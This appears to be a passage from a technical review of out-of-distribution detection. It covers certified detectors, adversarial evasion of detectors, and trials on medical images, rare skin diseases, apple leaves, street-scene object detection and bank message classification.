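A certificate from GOOD or ProoD applies only to the neighborhoods of the images it was computed for. The guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% applies to the SVHN test images, and the bound for any new image must be calculated separately. The evidence that the guarantees carry over from the auxiliary outliers to other datasets is experimental.

A certified limit also covers only small changes. Fog or a different camera angle can change many pixels by far more than 0.01. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, alters images so much that people can no longer recognize them, yet the classifier still gives the original answer. Detectors based on confidence or energy caught none of these images. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance caught all of them, though a further attack evaded it. Whether high confidence is a fault here depends on whether an unrecognizable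 image still has its original label.

GOOD and ProoD do not protect against attacks on familiar images. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave these attacks out, partly because robustness to them usually lowers accuracy. An attacker could still make the classifier mislabel a familiar scan, or lower its confidence so that a doctor has to review the scan. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats the resulting false alarms as a failure and trains against both kinds of attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies that its detector refuses every successful attack on a familiar input within a set distance, but the detector also refuses some unaltered inputs.

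*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) derives a condition for keeping right answers ranked above wrong ones. If no permitted change can move any confidence by more than γ, two answers whose confidences differ by more than 2γ must keep their order. For example, a right answer at 90% is guaranteed to stay above a wrong one at 60% if γ is 10 points, but not if it is 20. None of the confidence measures tested on models that answer questions about images met the condition. The condition is stricter than necessary, however, and one measure that failed it still ranked answers better than chance under attack.

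A user who accepts answers above a fixed confidence threshold needs a limit on the share of outliers that pass it, and this limit is harder to guarantee than an AUROC. Meinke and colleagues found that no method at the time, including ProoD, could guarantee a useful limit at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

A guarantee on one kind of error can also hold while the other kind gets worse. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false-alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives. In the stress test, an attacker moved each outlier's features toward those of the nearest familiar example. False alarms fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, so the certificate held. But the detector caught only 21.6% of outliers when the attacker moved them a quarter of the way, and 0.4% at three quarters, down from 61.5% without the attack.

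## Trials in medicine, agriculture, street scenes and language

Unfamiliar inputs also occur without an attacker, such as when a nurse leaves a ruler in a photograph of a mole, a patient has a disease that isn't on the classifier's list, or a mattress falls onto the road. Five studies of medical images, apple leaves and street scenes tested detectors on such inputs. All five used stored images, so they measured which inputs a detector would have flagged, but not how a doctor, farmer or car would have responded.

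### Marks on medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on medical images without added marks and tested them on images with marks. One classifier separated moles from other skin lesions, and its outliers were 250 photographs showing a ruler. The other sorted breast ultrasound scans into normal, benign and malignant, and its outliers were 228 annotated scans. A ruler doesn't change the diagnosis, so this tests covariate shift. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over five runs, for telling marked images from unmarked ones and wrong diagnoses from right ones.

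| Images and network | Marks, by confidence | Marks, by Mahalanobis distance | Wrong diagnoses, by confidence | Wrong diagnoses, by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 49.3% | 76.9% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 51.9% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Ultrasound, ResNet-18 | 55.8% | 77.1% | 66.3% | 52.7% |
| Ultrasound, VGG-16 | 52.4% | 72.5% | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Confidence was nearly useless for finding the marks, because a mark does not always make a network less certain. Anthony and Kamnitsas painted over each mark with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and compared the predictions before and after. The network was as confident on some marked images as on familiar ones, possibly because a mark can resemble a pattern that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis.

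The Mahalanobis distance was much better than confidence at finding marks but worse at catching wrong diagnoses. On ultrasound scans, it caught them little better than guessing. Confidence was not good either, with an AUROC of 62–66%, and a hospital relying on it would still accept many wrong diagnoses.

Guérin and colleagues argue that catching errors matters more than catching foreign inputs, so they would presumably still prefer confidence here. But some diagnoses in this test were right only because of the mark, and they made up a larger share of the remaining marked images after Anthony and Kamnitsas rejected low-confidence answers. These diagnoses count as successes in the test, although they could be wrong at a hospital where rulers appear alongside different diagnoses.

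Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend rejecting images first by distance and then by confidence. In their test, the classifier diagnosed the remaining images more accurately and fewer of them were marked, but this method rejected more images overall. The evidence is limited, since they had only about 140 unmarked skin photographs and 55 unmarked scans to test on. They also computed the distance from an early layer of the network, where previous work had found rulers easiest to detect. A hospital would not have that knowledge about an unknown kind of mark.

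Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the color of a mark in a photograph affects how well detection methods flag it. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones on about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or color charts, then tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink or charts. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like a lesion and outliers that resemble the training data are usually harder to detect.

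Two experiments suggest that color and brightness cause the difference. When the researchers digitally recolored the charts, most methods still did better on the charts that matched the lesions in color. In chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the network, the same method detected dark squares better.

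Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the features of familiar images vary a lot, and much of the difference between ink colors lies along those directions. Removing five of them from the features narrowed the gap between colors.

Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 AUROC points when the marks did not match the lesions in color, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. Five methods that change training, including outlier exposure and a reject class, lost an average of 6.5 points, though their losses varied widely. The auxiliary outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which resemble neither skin nor ink, so the study doesn't show how outlier exposure would perform with better examples.

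The marks that are hard to detect also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Detection in a clinic is likely to be worse than these AUROCs, because Anthony and colleagues chose each method's best settings separately for each kind of mark.

### Rare skin diseases

A classifier cannot give the right diagnosis for a disease that is not among its classes. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. The study treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as familiar classes and the other 199 as outliers.

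Clinics usually have a few examples of rare diseases, so Roy and colleagues included some of these examples in training. They divided the outliers by condition, using 68 conditions for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for testing. The test measures whether training on some rare diseases helps a network detect others, unlike the few-shot experiments of Fort and colleagues. The networks in the table were all pre-trained on JFT, a very large collection of natural images.

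| Method | AUROC, unseen conditions | Accuracy, familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One reject class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| 68 outlier classes | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes, hierarchical loss | 79.4% | 74.0% |

The auxiliary outliers were real skin diseases from the same collection, but outlier exposure still gained less than a point over ordinary confidence, so representative outliers were evidently not enough. A reject class trained on the same examples did better, and giving each rare disease its own class did better still. Roy and colleagues suggest that a single class fits such varied diseases poorly.

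The hierarchical loss adds a second term to the usual one:

loss = −log p_y(x) − λ log p(group of y | x).

The group probability is the total over the 26 familiar classes if the case has a familiar condition, or over the 68 outlier classes if it has a rare one. Suppose the network gives a rare rash a probability of 0.2 for the correct disease, 0.6 for other rare diseases and 0.2 for familiar ones. The first term is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the second is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, before weighting. The second term is smaller because it doesn't penalize confusing one rare disease with another. At test time, the outlier score is the total probability of the 68 outlier classes.

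The weight λ on the second term has to be small. At 0.1, the term raised the AUROC by about a point, roughly the variation between runs. At 1, the AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy on familiar conditions fell to 50.5%.

Training on more rare diseases raised the AUROC from 73.1% with 17 diseases to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so it isn't clear whether variety or quantity mattered more. In the CIFAR experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, the gains stopped at about 30 outlier classes.

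The choice of pre-training mattered less. With the hierarchical loss, replacing JFT with the smaller ImageNet lowered the AUROC from 79.4% to 77.0%. Further pre-training on unlabeled skin photographs gave 77.2% or 78.8%, depending on the method. An average of five networks with different pre-training reached 83.0% overall and 89.2% on the most dangerous conditions, though the test set had only 64 such cases.

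Roy and colleagues modeled the clinical consequences of mistakes, rather than observing them, by assigning each kind of mistake a penalty. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, as does diagnosing a rare disease as a familiar one. Declining to diagnose a familiar condition has a penalty of 0.5, and declining to diagnose a rare one has no penalty. The penalty was lowest when the five networks caught 92% of the rare diseases.

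That result depends heavily on how common rare diseases are. They made up 44% of the test cases but 22% of the whole collection. The five networks were 76.3% accurate on familiar conditions, so in the test set, answering every case would give an average penalty of 0.57, and declining every case would give 0.28. With 22% rare diseases, the penalties would be 0.40 and 0.39. A clinic with fewer rare cases would probably want a less cautious threshold than the one that looked best in the study.

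### Pictures that aren't apple leaves

An explicit outlier class did even better in agriculture, but on an easier test. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) had classifiers sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. Each network started as a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a varied set of objects outside the standard ImageNet classes. The table gives the AUROC for three sets of test outliers.

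| Method | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy-based training | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Explicit outlier class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

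Even with ImageNet pre-training, ordinary confidence was worse than guessing on cars and flowers. Its AUROC for flowers was 41.5%, although the paper's text gives 58%, which would still be poor. The network's features were much more informative than its confidence. The distance to the nearest training examples in feature space detected flowers with an AUROC of 81%.

Shah treats the outlier class as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor because it requires labeled outliers from the start of training. But outlier exposure and energy-based training used the same 1,600 pictures as outliers. The practical difference is that those two methods adjusted a finished classifier, while the outlier class required training a new one. For a farm service that can retrain its classifier, the outlier class is the obvious choice on these figures.

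The extra class may not explain all of the improvement, because the network that had it also replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which let every class get a low probability at once. That change alone nearly doubled the AUROC on flowers. Shah did not test an outlier class with a softmax and reports no repeated runs.

The study used only one set of outliers, so it also can't show how far the result depends on representative outliers. Cars, textures and flowers look quite different from close-ups of apple leaves, so a network could reject them by learning what such a close-up looks like. A leaf with an unfamiliar disease would be a harder test. The original data include rarer classes and leaves with several diseases, but Shah removed them to keep the task simple. A leaf classifier could have the same weakness as the extra class that Li and colleagues tested,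 which missed outliers unlike those used in training.

Outlier exposure was also harder to train here than on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues got their best results by using outliers from the start, but Shah could not get this to train stably on a dataset of about 10,000 images. When the outlier term had a large weight and the learning rate was high, the network gave nearly uniform probabilities even for apple leaves.

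### Unknown objects on the road

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and classifies each one. It normally treats anything outside its classes as background, so a mattress on the road may get no box, and therefore no confidence score to check. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues addressed this in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) by adding a class for unknown objects and training it on synthetic examples.

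Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street and got 90 kinds of object, including animals and household items. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint these into street photographs, either in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road. The generator sometimes painted nothing or replaced a car with another car, so they used a third model, Grounding DINO, to locate each new object and find the failures. They then fine-tuned detectors on 10,702 images with about 15,600 synthetic outliers.

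The test photographs contain real objects. The table compares a detector trained on synthetic outliers with one trained only on known classes.

| Test set and number of unknown objects | Known classes only: found / false alarms | With synthetic outliers: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle, 557 | 142 / 144 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly, 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound, 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

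The training clearly carried over to real objects. On RoadObstacle, the detector found 85% of them, compared with 25% when trained without outliers. But half of the boxes it labeled as unknown objects there were false alarms, as were two-thirds to three-quarters on the other two sets. This would be a serious problem for a car that brakes for unknown objects, and raising the threshold would make the detector miss more real ones. The detector trained without outliers has no class for unknown objects, so Ilyas and colleagues counted every box it drew as an unknown object, which makes its false alarms look worse.

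The new class did worst on RoadAnomaly, where it detected 57% of the objects. The dataset's pictures come from the web and were taken from different viewpoints than the training images. They also show dense groups, such as flocks of sheep, while the training images had at most three outliers each. Synthetic outliers therefore worked best on scenes that resembled the ones they were painted into.

Of the 90 kinds of object in the training images, 20 also occur in the test sets. To check whether the detector had merely learned to recognize these, Ilyas and colleagues retrained it without them. Average precision, which falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes, dropped by at most 1.5 points on any test set. Removing 20 kinds that do not occur in the tests lowered it by at most 0.5 points. With a detector based on Grounding DINO, the largest losses were about 4 points in both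 cases, so the variety of training objects seems to matter more than their overlap with the test sets. However, the detectors had been pre-trained on large collections of labeled objects, so many of the "unknown" objects were probably not new to them. The COCO dataset, for example, has a class for sheep.

A quarter of the synthetic outliers worked nearly as well as the full set. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 12.0% with none, 46.4% with a quarter and 48.7% with all of them. This fits the finding of Hendrycks and colleagues that the number of outliers matters little if they are varied.

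Correct labels mattered more. The generator had replaced 1,307 cars with other cars, and the detector had been training on these as unknown objects. Restoring their car labels raised average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Even with clean labels, average precision fell from 40.8% to 38.8% on known objects overall and by 3.5 points on bicycles. A small loss on bicycles could matter more to a car's safety than a large gain on mattresses, since cars encounter bicycles every day.

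### Requests outside a text classifier's categories

Hendrycks and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, ran their text experiments on research datasets, not on messages sent to a working service. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about systems such as one that sorts a bank's customer messages into lost cards, transfers and mortgages.

The closest laboratory test is probably Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup experiment, in which confidence was only a mediocre detector of posts on new subjects. Outlier exposure and pre-trained transformers later gave better results on text, but the outliers in those tests came from other datasets and so differed in style and format as well as subject. Customers probably write about pensions much as they write about mortgages, so these methods may do worse at the bank than they did in those tests.

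These experiments also measured only the probabilities that the network computes. A bank that uses a language model as its classifier could instead ask the model to state its confidence in words. Good results for computed probabilities don't show that this stated confidence would drop when a request is outside the categories.

The bank could train an explicit outlier class on spam, greetings and messages meant for other companies, but it couldn't collect questions about a product it hasn't launched. To find out how often the classifier fails on such questions, its staff would have to label a random sample of all incoming messages. If they checked only the messages the classifier was unsure about, they would miss a pension question that it had confidently filed under mortgages.

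### Where outliers can be anticipated

Some outliers result from how people use a system. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of software that reads photographs of the retina. Pictures of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can enter its workflow by mistake. A clinic can easily collect examples of these mistakes. Results from Shah and from Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that an explicit outlier class would then catch nearly all of them.

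Training on some rare diseases and road objects helped classifiers detect others, but many errors remained. Ordinary outlier exposure improved detection of rare skin diseases by 0.8 AUROC points, close to the 0.3 points that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images. In both tests the outliers closely resembled the familiar classes. The large gains on cars and flowers in Shah's study match the laboratory results for outliers very unlike the familiar classes.

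A clinic can't prepare examples of a disease nobody has described or a mark nobody has made on a photograph. Feature distances need no examples of outliers, but they worked less well on black ink than on red, and a clinic couldn't have known this before seeing both. Outlier exposure may also lower accuracy on altered images of familiar classes, as it did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Shah tested their classifiers on familiar conditions photographed in a new way, so a clinic or farm that changes its cameras would have to check whether accuracy falls.
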